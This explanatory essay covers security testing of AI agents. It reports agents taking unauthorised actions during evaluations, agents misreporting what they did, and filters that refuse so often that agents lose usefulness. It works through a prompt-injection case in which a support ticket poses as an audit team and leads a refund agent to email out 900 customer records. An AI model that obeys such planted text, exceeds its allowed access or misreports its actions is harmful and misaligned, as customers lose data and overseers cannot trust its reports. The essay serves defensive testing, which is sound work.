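# Security testing for software in which an AI model makes decisions

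## What security testing takes for granted, and what an agent changes

Security testing is the search for ways to make software leak, alter or destroy what it should protect, before an attacker finds them. Its methods were developed for programs whose programmers had specified in code how to handle each kind of input. Agents fit that description poorly. An agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, has a tool carry it out, and reads the result. Companies now give agents access to mailboxes, code repositories and customer databases. Most of an agent is still conventional code, and conventional tests still find bugs in it. The new problem is that the model chooses each action based on text, some of which strangers can write.

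### The established disciplines

In the United States, the closest thing to an agreed minimum for developers is the list of eleven techniques in *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (2021). Black, Guttman and Okun compiled the list after a presidential order on cybersecurity, and it covers what developers should already have been doing. They add that some kinds of software, including machine-learning code, also need specialised testing, but do not elaborate.

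Threat modelling comes first because it needs only a design. Engineers draw how data flows between the parts of a system and mark the trust boundaries, where the level of trust changes, such as between the public internet and a private network. According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, calls across a trust boundary often need authentication and authorisation, and data crossing it may need to be validated or blocked. Threat modelling therefore assumes that the designers know where the boundaries are.

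To test access control, a tester signs in as each kind of user, attempts each operation, and compares the result with the table of who may do what. Whoever writes that table assumes that each permission has a fixed caller, and therefore that a request made under the caller's name reflects what the caller wants.

Static analysis examines code without running it. In source-to-sink analysis, a scanner looks for a path from a source, where untrusted data enters a program, to a sink, an operation where that data can do harm. A classic example is SQL injection, in which text from a web form ends up inside a database command. The method requires control flow to be visible in the code, because a scanner can follow only the paths that exist there.

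Fuzzing runs a program on enormous numbers of machine-generated inputs. A greybox fuzzer mutates inputs and uses lightweight instrumentation to find and keep those that cause new behaviour. In practice, new behaviour mostly means reaching a branch of the code that no earlier input reached. Code coverage has always been an imperfect proxy for behaviour. Black and colleagues ask for tests that execute at least 80% of a program's statements, but also warn that very high coverage "guarantees little". The fuzzer's oracle, the rule for deciding whether the observed behaviour is a failure, is often as crude as checking whether the program crashed.

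Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Under the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) from NIST, the US standards institute, they plan, look for weaknesses, attack and report, and a successful attack verifies the weakness. One successful attack is enough evidence only if the exploit is repeatable, because the developers need to run it again after the repair to check that it fails.

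Regression testing preserves the findings from such work. Each test reproduces an old bug, and the team reruns all the tests whenever someone changes the code, assuming that the results hold until the next change. NIST treats penetration test results as lasting even longer, suggesting that one test a year may be sufficient given the cost and risk.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019) sets out a sequence for handling vulnerabilities, in which the vendor receives a report, verifies it, develops a remedy, releases it and follows up. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts a similar idea into law. From 11 December 2027, it will require products with digital elements to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" and to allow for later fixes through security updates. Fines run up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide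 turnover, whichever is higher. Both the standard and the law assume that a verified report points to a defect and that someone can fix it.

### How an agent runs

The agent loop itself is short enough to write out.

1. The surrounding program assembles an input for the model: the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the task.
2. The model returns text, which is either a final answer or a tool call, meaning a request, with arguments, for the program to do something such as query a database or send an email.
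3. The program parses the tool call and executes it, with credentials that the program holds.
4. The program appends the result to the input and calls the model again, until the model returns a final answer or the program reaches some limit on steps.

A conventional script also calls tools in sequence, but an agent's model selects the tools and builds the arguments at run time, so the sequence can vary from run to run even on similar inputs (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026, *ChainFuzzer*). An agent's trace is the ordered record of its tool calls, arguments and results in one run. A small deviation early in a trace, such as taking a different field from a search result, can change everything after it.

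*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, compares an agent's workflow to the code of traditional software. In the most flexible agents, the model defines that workflow as it goes. Taken literally, the comparison means that such an agent has a new program on every run, which nobody can review beforehand. Black and colleagues state that verification also assumes standard language semantics and a correct interpreter or compiler. When the instructions are in English, the interpreter is the model, and there is no specification for judging whether it interprets them correctly.

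The security problem arises when an agent assembles the model's input. A language model takes a single sequence of tokens, small pieces of text, and computes a continuation. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 technical blog post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that current agents generally have to combine trusted developer instructions and other data into one input. Developers label the parts, and model makers train their models to give the labels weight. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence, and their effect is a learned tendency, which can fail. A model has no second channel that would let developers send instructions and data separately, as database programmers can with a command and its values.

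This makes indirect prompt injection possible. The attacker hides instructions in data that the agent will read, such as a web page, a shared document or an email, and waits for the agent to fetch it. US government papers call this agent hijacking. Kim and colleagues describe an attacker outside the system who cannot talk to the agent and can only plant text where the agent may read it. They consider this attacker the most constrained of those they study (the others type into the agent directly or have access to its internals) and also highly realistic. The incidents they list include a prompt injection that gave access to private GitHub repositories. They also distinguish injection from false data, such as a bogus value in a payment field, which misleads an agent without giving it an instruction. The distinction matters for support desks, where some customers have always made false claims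 about broken goods.

### The confused deputy

Text that works as an instruction would do little harm in a program with no power to act, so the problem also depends on what the program has the authority to do. This part of the problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about which language features people used and wrote them to its own file, (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its home directory. The billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory. One user learned that name and gave it as the destination for debugging output.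 Because the compiler's license covered that file, the operating system let the compiler open it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy then looks for the faulty line and cannot find one. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to write elsewhere. It could refuse to write in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access might want it to, and the directory had not yet been named when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse to write to (SYSX)BILL, but then somebody would have to amend the compiler for every new sensitive file. He concludes that the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong on the day the compiler received its licence. This is a problem for testers. Black and colleagues exclude file and execution permissions from the scope of their minimum standard, so a developer could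 follow it fully, rerun every regression test, and never examine the change that caused the fault.

A confused deputy is a program with more authority than its requester, which the requester manipulates into using that authority for the requester's own ends. The compiler wrote statistics under its own licence and debugging output on behalf of the user, but it had no way to indicate to the operating system which of the two it was doing. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by declaring whose authority it was using. This worked for programs with two sources of authority, but some applications soon needed more.

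Hardy came to prefer capabilities as the remedy. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and authorises the holder to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, so a user without a capability for the billing records cannot use the compiler to write to them.

An agent is a harder case than the compiler in one respect. The programmers who wrote the compiler knew whom each write was for and lacked only a way to express it. In an agent, the model derives the action from a mixture of text from the developer, the user and possibly a stranger, so there may be no point in the code where a programmer could truthfully declare whose request it is.

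### A refund agent, run twice

Suppose an ordinary online shop runs a refund agent on its support desk. The agent has four tools, which let it read support tickets, query the customer database, issue refunds and send emails. All four run under one service account, which can read the whole customer table, refund up to €100 per order, and send mail from the shop's address to anyone. The developer has instructed the agent to read the ticket, check the order, refund the customer if the complaint is justified, and write to confirm. Anyone with a web browser can file a ticket.

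On Kim and colleagues' scales of flexibility, this agent is at the most flexible end for workflow, because the model decides it, and for action, because the agent can move money and send data out. It is less flexible in its choice of tools, because the shop picked all four.

Two tickets arrive. In ticket 4127 a customer reports a cracked kettle. Ticket 4128 contains much the same complaint, from an attacker who has bought a kettle, followed by one more paragraph. In it the attacker poses as the shop's audit team and asks for this month's customer list at an outside address before any refund goes out. The traces might look like this:

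| Tool call | Ticket 4127, normal run | Ticket 4128, hijacked run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read ticket: cracked kettle, order 88213 | Read ticket: cracked kettle, order 88240, and the "audit" paragraph |
| 2 | Query database for order 88213: €40, delivered | Query database for order 88240: €40, delivered |
| 3 | Refund €40 on order 88213 | Query database for all orders this month: 900 names and addresses |
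| 4 | Email the customer to confirm | Email the 900 records to the outside address |
| 5 | | Refund €40 on order 88240 |
| 6 | | Email the attacker to confirm the refund |

The hijacked run ends like the normal one, with a refund and a polite email. A manager who looks only at closed tickets will see two complaints about broken kettles and won't be able to tell that one of the runs was hijacked.

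The trust boundaries fail at the first call. The shop's threat model has a boundary at the ticket form, where a filter strips scripts and oversized attachments. The attacker's paragraph passes because it is plain English, like a legitimate complaint. The boundary that matters is inside the model's input, between the shop's instructions and the ticket, and no component enforces it. Treating tickets as hostile would not be enough, because customers type their own names and delivery notes, so the supposedly internal database also returns strangers' text. Microsoft's STRIDE checklist of threat types covers part of this attack. "Information disclosure" fits the outcome, and "spoofing" loosely fits the false audit team. But the attacker did not defeat a login, and the service account gained no new privileges.

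That last point is also why the permission tests don't help. The shop's permission table lets the account read customer records and send email, so it allows both the bulk query and the outgoing email. The agent uses the same account in both runs, but in the second it follows a stranger's instructions. Hardy's compiler was misused in the same way. Testing each tool separately doesn't help either, since every call in the hijacked trace would be reasonable in some support task. Wu and colleagues give a similar example from software development, where a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug and the agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step suits the request, but together they run a stranger's code with the agent's permissions.

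A static scanner can't usefully analyze the route from ticket to email. In the code, the ticket text goes into a request to the model, and a tool call comes back to a dispatcher that can run any of the four tools with any arguments they accept. A scanner that treats the request to the model as the end of the data flow will find no path. One that assumes anything going into the model may come out anywhere will report a path from every source to every sink, and its report will be the same whether the agent is robust or easily manipulated. A coverage-guided fuzzer doesn't help either, because ticket 4127 has already exercised practically every line of code that ticket 4128 uses, and neither run crashes.

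A penetration tester may find the attack anyway, but when they submit the ticket again to show the developers, the agent may refund the kettle and ignore the audit paragraph. CAISI notes that an agent given exactly the same task twice can produce different results. Testers already face this problem in some other software. Black and colleagues caution that a fuzzer's saved input may not help developers when a failure is non-deterministic, and they mention threads, interacting processes and distributed computing as cases. With the refund agent, the problem affects every finding. If the attack fails once, that does not show that the ticket is harmless or, after a repair, that the repair worked.

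The shop can still save ticket 4128 as a regression test. Suppose the agent passes it a hundred times out of a hundred in March, and in April the model's supplier puts a new version behind the same interface. The shop's repository records no change, nothing triggers a rerun, and the March result no longer describes the current product. Hardy's compiler had a milder form of this weakness. Its behaviour also changed while its code did not, but a member of Tymshare's staff had to grant the licence first.

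When a customer whose address has leaked complains, the shop opens a vulnerability report. Receiving and verifying the report is fairly easy because the trace is in the logs. Developing a remedy is harder because it is hard to say what the defect is. The dispatcher ran a well-formed call, the database answered a valid query and the mail server delivered a message. The shop can block the outside address or add a warning about false auditors to the instructions, but the attacker can register another address or pose as somebody else. The shop can also ask the supplier for a more resistant model, though that might not stop the attack. Preventing the agent from emailing anyone but the customer on the ticket would stop this theft, but it would also remove a feature that some staff want. It is unclear which of these steps, if any, would leave the product free of a "known exploitable vulnerability"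 in the European sense.

Practitioners and researchers draw four lessons from cases like this, and many hold more than one. Some regard the agent as one more application, and would add threat model entries and test cases to existing security programmes rather than replace them. Others argue that the model's resistance to injected instructions has become a security property of the product, and that testers must measure it by attacking the model and counting how often the attacks succeed. Some people who build testing tools want to remake fuzzers and analysers so that they work on prompts, chains of tools and traces. Others assume that the model will sometimes obey the wrong text. They would set limits in ordinary code that returns the same verdict on the same request whatever the model outputs, and focus testing on those limits.

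## The view that existing security programmes need extending, not replacing

The refund agent's dispatcher, customer database, payment service and mail server are ordinary software that the shop's engineers already know how to test. Only the model is unfamiliar, and security engineers have dealt with untrustworthy components before. Web developers, for example, cannot trust what a browser sends, because the user may have altered the page or may be sending requests from a script. Competent developers therefore check every request on the server. People who want to extend existing security programmes would treat the model the same way, as one component whose output an attacker may have written.

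This assumption saves a great deal of work, because a tester can see that the shop has a problem without measuring how often the model obeys the "audit" paragraph in ticket 4128. To steal 900 customer records, the attacker needed an account that could read the whole customer table and a mail tool that could send to any address. A tester who had never heard of prompt injection could have found both by reading the configuration and objected to them on grounds that are decades old.

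A browser's request comes with one user's login, so the server can look up what that user may do. The model's request differs because it comes with the service account's login, whoever wrote the text that prompted it. Adding rows to a checklist is therefore not enough to extend the old permission tests. They must also take account of who asked, which the shop's permission table does not record.

### What the US consultation found

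The best evidence of how many practitioners hold this view comes from a US government consultation. In NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, published on 8 January 2026, CAISI asked developers, deployers and researchers how to secure agents that can change things outside themselves. It focused on the risks that the model adds: attacks through hostile data, planted backdoors, and models that do damage without an attacker. It set aside flaws that agents share with other software, such as broken authentication. It also asked which existing cybersecurity guidelines suit agents and where established practice might be inappropriate.

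Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) count more than 80 substantive comments filed in March in response to NIST's request for information, in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a roundup for the Technology Policy Institute. NIST published its own summary, AI 800-5, in May. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring novel threats, and that the fundamentals of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adaptation to deal with agents satisfactorily.

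That agreement is weaker evidence than a test result. NIST had pointed commenters to its existing frameworks, and many of the companies that replied have presumably built compliance programmes around them. "Adaptation" can also mean anything from one more line in a threat model to a new discipline. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the most common position in the filings was that NIST should add agent-specific supplements to its current documents rather than build a parallel framework. They attribute this position to Amazon and Microsoft, among others.

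Commenters disagreed more about what the supplements should contain. Many wanted each agent to have its own verifiable identity and narrowly scoped credentials, but several were promoting their own technology as the basis. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever design NIST picks could become a barrier to entry for everyone else. Trade associations wanted voluntary guidance that does not prescribe particular designs. Anthropic, which makes both models and agents, argued in its response that too little attention to security will cause serious harm, but that detailed rules could lock in designs before anyone knows which work best. ACT, an association of app developers, worried that guidance written with the largest companies in mind would shut out small ones. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that the guidance would be voluntary in practice, because courts, insurers and government buyers tend to adopt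 NIST standards as their measure of reasonable care.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a non-profit supported by AI companies, took a middle position. It argued that conventional controls can govern the tools and the environment but cannot deal with every risk from the model and the software around it. Its four main concerns were unsafe configuration, rogue actions, disclosure of sensitive data, and tampering with models during training. It called the first a foundational lesson from traditional cybersecurity, since a badly configured agent can turn a small manipulation into a large breach. It recommended guidance on how to grant agents access to tools, and work on how several agents can interact safely. It also wanted research into resistance to prompt injection, including attacks on highly realistic production environments, into reliability where the stakes are high, and into repeatable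 methods of evaluation.

Academic computer scientists were less confident about the old methods. Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026) wrote *CRA and CCC’s Response to the Notice of Request for Information* on behalf of the Computing Research Association and its Computing Community Consortium. They describe debugging an agent as "incredibly difficult" and say it is unclear how anyone should delegate credentials to one. They also say there is currently no way to audit an agent's actions. That claim is too strong if auditing means keeping records, because a competently built agent leaves a trace, though it is fairer if auditing means establishing on whose behalf the agent acted.

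Greenstadt and colleagues want to re-examine fuzz testing and what counts as a failure of input sanitisation, the practice of removing or neutralising dangerous content before a program uses it. Fuzz testing an agent is complicated because the agent can respond in so many ways, and flaws may appear only under conditions that are hard to predict. A sanitiser can neutralise characters that have special meanings in a database command, but the audit paragraph in ticket 4128 is dangerous only because of what it means. A filter strict enough to remove every request for information would also remove most customer complaints. The shop can still fuzz its dispatcher with malformed tool calls and sanitise the values that reach its database, but neither measure stops a well-formed call that nobody at the shop wanted.

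### The refund agent's data flows

Threat modelling needs the least adaptation. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to prepare for incidents by cataloguing every non-human identity, including service accounts and the keys that programs use to log in, and mapping data flows from end to end.

Suppose the shop decides to make its agent more useful by letting it search the returns policy and the manufacturers' manuals, keep short notes between tickets, and look up parcels with a courier company's tracking tool. Each addition exposes the model to text from new people.

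| What the model reads | Who can influence the text |
|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | The shop's developers |
| Support ticket | Anyone with a web browser |
| Order record | The shop, and the customer, who types the name and delivery note |
| Returns policy and manuals | Shop staff and every manufacturer that supplies a manual |
| Agent's notes | Anyone whose text the model had read when it wrote them |
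| Description of the tracking tool | The courier company |

A note that the agent writes after reading a hostile ticket can carry the attacker's instructions into later runs. This risk is easy to miss because the agent's own notes look internal.

Since the engineers cannot enforce a boundary inside the model's input, a prudent rule is to trust a tool call no more than the least trustworthy text the model read before making it. Under this rule, none of the refund agent's calls can be trusted, because the model reads the courier's tool description before making even the first one. The useful boundary is therefore between the model and the dispatcher, which is ordinary code and can check a call and refuse it.

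The diagram should also show where data leaves the system. Email is the obvious route, but data also leaves through the tracking tool, because the agent sends the courier whatever it puts in the parcel-number field. A hijacked agent could put a customer's address there. Engineers may miss this if they think of the tool as a way to fetch information.

### An authorisation matrix that records who asked

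The shop's old permission table showed only which accounts could perform which operations. A table for agents needs to show who asked, whose credentials the program uses, which records it touches, and what it does with them. For the cracked kettle on ticket 4127, part of it might look like this.

| Who asked | Whose credentials | Which records | Which action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer on ticket 4127 | Agent's service account | Order 88213, their own | Read | Allow |
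| Customer on ticket 4127 | Agent's service account | Order 88213, their own | Refund up to the €40 paid | Allow once |
| Customer on ticket 4127 | Agent's service account | Order 88213, their own | Email to the address on the order | Allow |
| Customer on ticket 4127 | Agent's service account | Order 88213, their own | Email to any other address | Refuse |
| Customer on ticket 4127 | Agent's service account | Order 88240, another customer's | Read | Refuse |
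| Customer on ticket 4127 | Agent's service account | All orders this month | Read | Refuse |
| Manager signed in to the shop's system | Manager's own login | All orders this month | Read | Allow |

The table has no row for an "audit team" that exists only in the text of a ticket. The program treats whoever filed the ticket as the requester. To fill in the table, the shop must also settle some disagreements. Staff who want the agent to email couriers or manufacturers must now specify which addresses it may write to and which records it may send.

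Each row gives the testers at least one test, and these tests run without the model. A script opens a session for ticket 4127 and sends the dispatcher a tool call for order 88240, worded exactly as the model would word it. The dispatcher must refuse the call, and the database log must show no query. Web testers do much the same when they change the order number in a web address to see whether somebody else's order appears. The script then sends the same call in a session for ticket 4128, which does concern order 88240, and the call must succeed. Without this second check, a broken tool that refuses every call would pass.

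The testers also need to check how the dispatcher determines which ticket it is serving. If it takes the ticket number from the model's arguments, a hijacked model can supply a different number, and the matrix protects nothing. So the script opens a session for ticket 4127, puts 4128 in the arguments, and checks that the dispatcher uses the session's ticket number.

Refunds need their own edge cases. The service account can refund up to €100 per order, so a tester tries to refund €100 on the €40 kettle, then tries to refund €40 twice. The tester then sends two €40 refunds at the same moment, because both may pass the check before either changes the balance. Testers have run tests like these on payment systems for years. The tests take little effort and give the same result on every run, provided the dispatcher's rules are ordinary code and the test data stays the same.

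With the shop's current configuration, the agent would fail the tests for the other customer's order, the monthly list and the outside email address. Every row for the agent also shows the same service account, which is a separate weakness because one bug in the dispatcher would expose the whole customer table. A login that lasts for one run and opens only one customer's records would let the database also block requests for other customers' records.

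The matrix cannot verify that a kettle is really cracked, so it caps some losses without preventing them. A customer can still obtain €40 by lying, and an attacker can do so by injecting an instruction that merely makes the agent more generous.

### A penetration test with four ways in

Direct tool tests cover only the cases their writers thought of. Penetration testers look for others, and they test the whole agent, including the model. They agree with the shop on which outcomes count as a breach, such as an email with another customer's data or a refund on an order that no ticket mentions. They fill the test database with invented customers whose details appear nowhere else, so that a leaked address is easy to recognise. Then they try each route by which a stranger's text can reach the model.

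The ticket form is the simplest route. Testers file complaints as a customer would, putting instructions to the agent in the message, an attachment or the name field. They should vary the pretext as well as the wording, because an agent that ignores someone posing as an auditor may still obey someone posing as a courier.

To test retrieved documents, the testers first find out who can change them. If a manufacturer can replace a manual without anyone at the shop reading it, the testers put an instruction in a kettle's manual and file a harmless ticket about the kettle. The attack can work only if the agent finds the page with the instruction, so the testers record whether it did. Otherwise they might mistake a failed search for a successful defence.

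Testing an agent's memory requires two runs. In the first, testers submit a ticket designed to make the agent save a note, perhaps that a certain address belongs to the accounts department. In the second, they submit an ordinary complaint from a different customer and check whether the agent uses the note. Anyone who investigated only the second run would find nothing wrong with its ticket. The testers need to save a copy of the notes as evidence and erase the originals before the next attempt, or notes left by a successful attempt will contaminate later results.

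Tool descriptions are the least familiar route. The model receives the courier's description with the list of available tools, so a hostile sentence in it can work even if the agent never calls the tool. The testers run a stand-in for the courier's server, wait until the shop has approved the tool, and then change the description. If the agent picks up the new text without anyone reviewing it, that is a finding even if the model has not obeyed the text. Greenstadt and colleagues raise the related concern that developers may assemble agents from many tools and pieces of middleware, yet rarely test a whole system in-house from end to end.

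In every case the evidence comes from the trace and from the systems the agent acted on, because the agent's own account can be wrong. An agent may report that it ignored a suspicious request when it actually sent the email, or report sending an email that was never sent.

### Shared test cases and official controls

Web testers have long worked from shared collections of written test cases, so that a finding doesn't depend entirely on who did the test. The *AI Testing Guide* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, extends that approach to AI systems. The guide reached version 1 in November 2025, but OWASP still classes it as an incubator project, so organisations should treat it as a starting point rather than a settled standard.

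A web tester would type a script into the delivery-note field, open the page where staff view orders, and check whether the script runs. An agent tester starts in the same field but has to look for the result elsewhere. A test case for the refund agent could run as follows.

1. Create two invented customers with one order each. In the first customer's delivery note, write an instruction to include the second customer's address in the reply.
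2. File a plain complaint about a cracked kettle as the first customer.
3. Let the agent finish. Save the trace, together with the versions of the model, the instructions and the tool descriptions.
4. Search the trace for queries on the second order, and search the test mail server for the second customer's address.
5. Restore the database and the agent's notes, and repeat the run.

If the address appears in outgoing mail, the agent has failed. If the agent queried the second order but sent nothing, the testers report a lesser failure, because it followed the note until the last step. A web tester could usually stop after one attempt and would rarely need to record so many versions.

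A test case shows how to look for a weakness, but it doesn't settle which protections a product should have. In the United States, many organisations take those from NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system, which is the sort of supplement many commenters requested. In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper that proposed separate AI overlays for single agents and for systems of several agents. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both as proposed use cases in October 2026. The only overlay text there was an annotated outline for predictive AI, from January. The project's name changed recently because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". A shop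 that wants official controls for its refund agent must still make its own selection from the general catalogue.

NIST also plans to extend its existing incident response guide, SP 800-61, to cover AI, and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Extending existing programmes will require rewriting some terms, because the official definition of a cybersecurity incident largely depends on someone acting without lawful authority or breaking a security policy. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that its current definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

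### Keeping the agent inside the test environment

Accidents have always happened in penetration tests. A tester who mistypes a range of network addresses can probe somebody else's machines, which is one reason testers agree on a written scope before they start. Testing an agent adds a new way for this to happen, because the agent also chooses actions and may choose one outside the scope.

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. That count comes from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. About half reached an outside party. Those affected included the AI model host Hugging Face, an Australian government health portal and US State Department forms. The author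 believes the true number is above 80, but he does not list the cases, and he works for a security company.

The causes he reports are mundane. Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures and faults in the harness, the software that runs the model during a test. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left its test machines connected to the internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Such instructions do not disconnect the machines, and they may make matters worse, because a model that has read that its targets are simulated has less reason to leave them alone.

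In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The agencies recommend running agents on single-use infrastructure, giving them only the access the task requires, and restricting the network to a list of approved destinations behind a monitored gateway. They advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and to test containment by attacking it before relying on it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they also advise operators to confirm after an incident that the monitors, logs, approved-destination lists and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agent.

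The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision, but much of their advice suits the shop. The test agent should work on a copy of the system with invented customers, a payment service that moves no money, and a mail server that accepts every message and delivers none. The agent should hold no password that works in the live shop. Before switching it on, a tester uses the same machine to run an ordinary script that tries to reach an outside website, the live database and the real mail server. All three attempts must fail, and the gateway's log must show them. The tester also triggers the shutdown once, to check that it stops a run in progress.

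One connection usually has to stay open, because the model runs on its supplier's servers. If the supplier also offers web search from those servers, the agent can reach the internet without passing through the shop's gateway, so the shop has to turn that feature off separately. Isolation also makes the test less realistic. The Frontier Model Forum wants attacks tested in highly realistic environments, but a sealed copy with 20 invented customers leaves out much of the untidy text that a live support desk accumulates.

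The agencies' central term, a "control incident", covers only uninstructed actions by an agent. They exclude actions caused by prompt injection because they count these as instructed by the attacker. The term could therefore cover the shop's test agent leaving its environment during a routine task, but not the agent emailing a real person because a tester had planted an instruction. The shop needs the same barriers for both. The TechRadar author criticises the exclusion and complains that outsiders learned of some breaches late. By his account, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the event, when many organisations would have been about to delete logs that they keep for 90 days.

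### When an attack works only once

Critics of the extending view object that penetration testing depends on repeatable attacks, and attacks on agents often cannot be repeated. *Agent Security RFI*, another response to the NIST consultation, says that developers can trace a vulnerability in conventional software to particular lines of code, patch those lines and test that the patch works. It says an agent's vulnerabilities are harder to reproduce, cannot be patched as precisely, and may persist in other contexts even after retraining. Investigators have the same difficulty after real attacks. Participants at a NIST workshop in May said it was difficult to reproduce an incident when a system gives different outputs under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

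Extenders can answer much of this by separating what the model did from what the surrounding program allowed. The model obeys ticket 4128 on some runs and not on others, so the testers can only report how often it happened. But the mail tool will send 900 records to an outside address every time it receives a call to do so. The testers can take that call from the trace of the one successful attack, restore the session and the database to their state at that moment, and send the call to the dispatcher without the model, which reproduces the failure reliably. The developers can then fix it in a few lines, and the testers can confirm the fix in the usual way. The recorded call can become a regression test that remains valid after the supplier changes the model.

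This works only when the harmful run contains a call the shop is willing to forbid. If someone uses a ticket to persuade the agent to refund €40 for a kettle that never broke, every call in the trace is one the shop wants to allow, and replaying them reveals no fault. The shop can tolerate that loss, but an agent that approves loans or accepts changes to source code can do far more damage without exceeding its permissions. Direct tests of its tools will not reveal how easily a stranger can persuade it to do so.

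## The view that the model's own resistance must be measured

Many people who build and evaluate models think cases like the agent that approves loans show why the model should be tested directly. Within the limits set by the surrounding code, the model decides what happens, so its resistance to manipulation is a security property of the product. On this view, a company that hasn't measured that resistance doesn't know how secure its agent is.

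Government evaluators hold this view partly because models differ so much in how well they resist attack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends comparative testing to help people choose a model for an agent. CAISI had earlier found that attackers could hijack DeepSeek's models more easily than leading American ones. In some cases, the hijacked DeepSeek models sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

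Scale gives model developers a further reason to measure the model's own resistance. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can hide one instruction on a public web page and reach every agent that reads it, without picking a victim. If thousands of companies build on the same model, they share its weaknesses, and only the developer can retrain it.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts (or of attacked tasks) in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Testers count both the successes and the total in different ways, so published rates are seldom comparable.

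### How AgentDojo scores an agent

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the framework that much of the later work uses. It has four simulated environments, each with its own data and tools. A user task is an ordinary request, such as counting the appointments on a given day. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as emailing the user's security code to a stranger. Every pairing of a user task with an injection task in the same environment is one security case.

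| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

By June 2026 the number of combinations had passed 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

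A single case runs as follows.

1. The framework loads the environment's data, which has blanks where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. It fills the blanks with the attack text.
2. The agent receives the user task and calls tools until it finishes. The calls really change the simulated data, so an email that the agent sends turns up in the outbox.
3. A utility function, written for that user task, inspects the agent's answer and the data before and after the run, and decides whether the agent did the job.
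4. A security function, written for that injection task, checks whether the attacker's goal came about.

Each user task also comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, so testers can put the attack somewhere the agent will look. Both checks are ordinary code. Other benchmarks let a language model judge the outcome, but Debenedetti and colleagues worried that an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too.

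The framework reports three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. Targeted attack success rate is the share in which the attacker gets what they wanted. The last two need not add up to 100%, because a confused agent can complete neither the user's task nor the attacker's. In the hijacked run on ticket 4128, the shop's agent paid the refund correctly but also leaked 900 records, so the run would count as a success for the attacker and a failure of utility under attack.

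Security scores are easy to misread without the utility scores beside them. An agent that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero. In the 2024 tests, a filter that stopped the agent when it detected a possible injection raised so many false alarms that the agent became much less useful. A low attack success rate can also reflect incompetence. More capable models tended to be easier to attack that year, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often obeyed the injection but failed to complete the attacker's task. One attacker's task in the travel tests never succeeded. It required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details, and the agent often did only one of the two, which scored as zero. AgentDojo can give an attacker's goal to the agent openly, as a user task, to test whether it is achievable.

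Those scores are out of date, since the best models of the time solved fewer than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack. The design has lasted better, partly because Debenedetti and colleagues meant the attacks to change. A tester can add a new attack by writing one function that takes the attacker's goal and returns the text for each blank.

### The CAISI experiment of January 2025

CAISI showed how much a score can depend on the attacks used. It tested an agent running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October 2024 and which was one of the best performers on AgentDojo.

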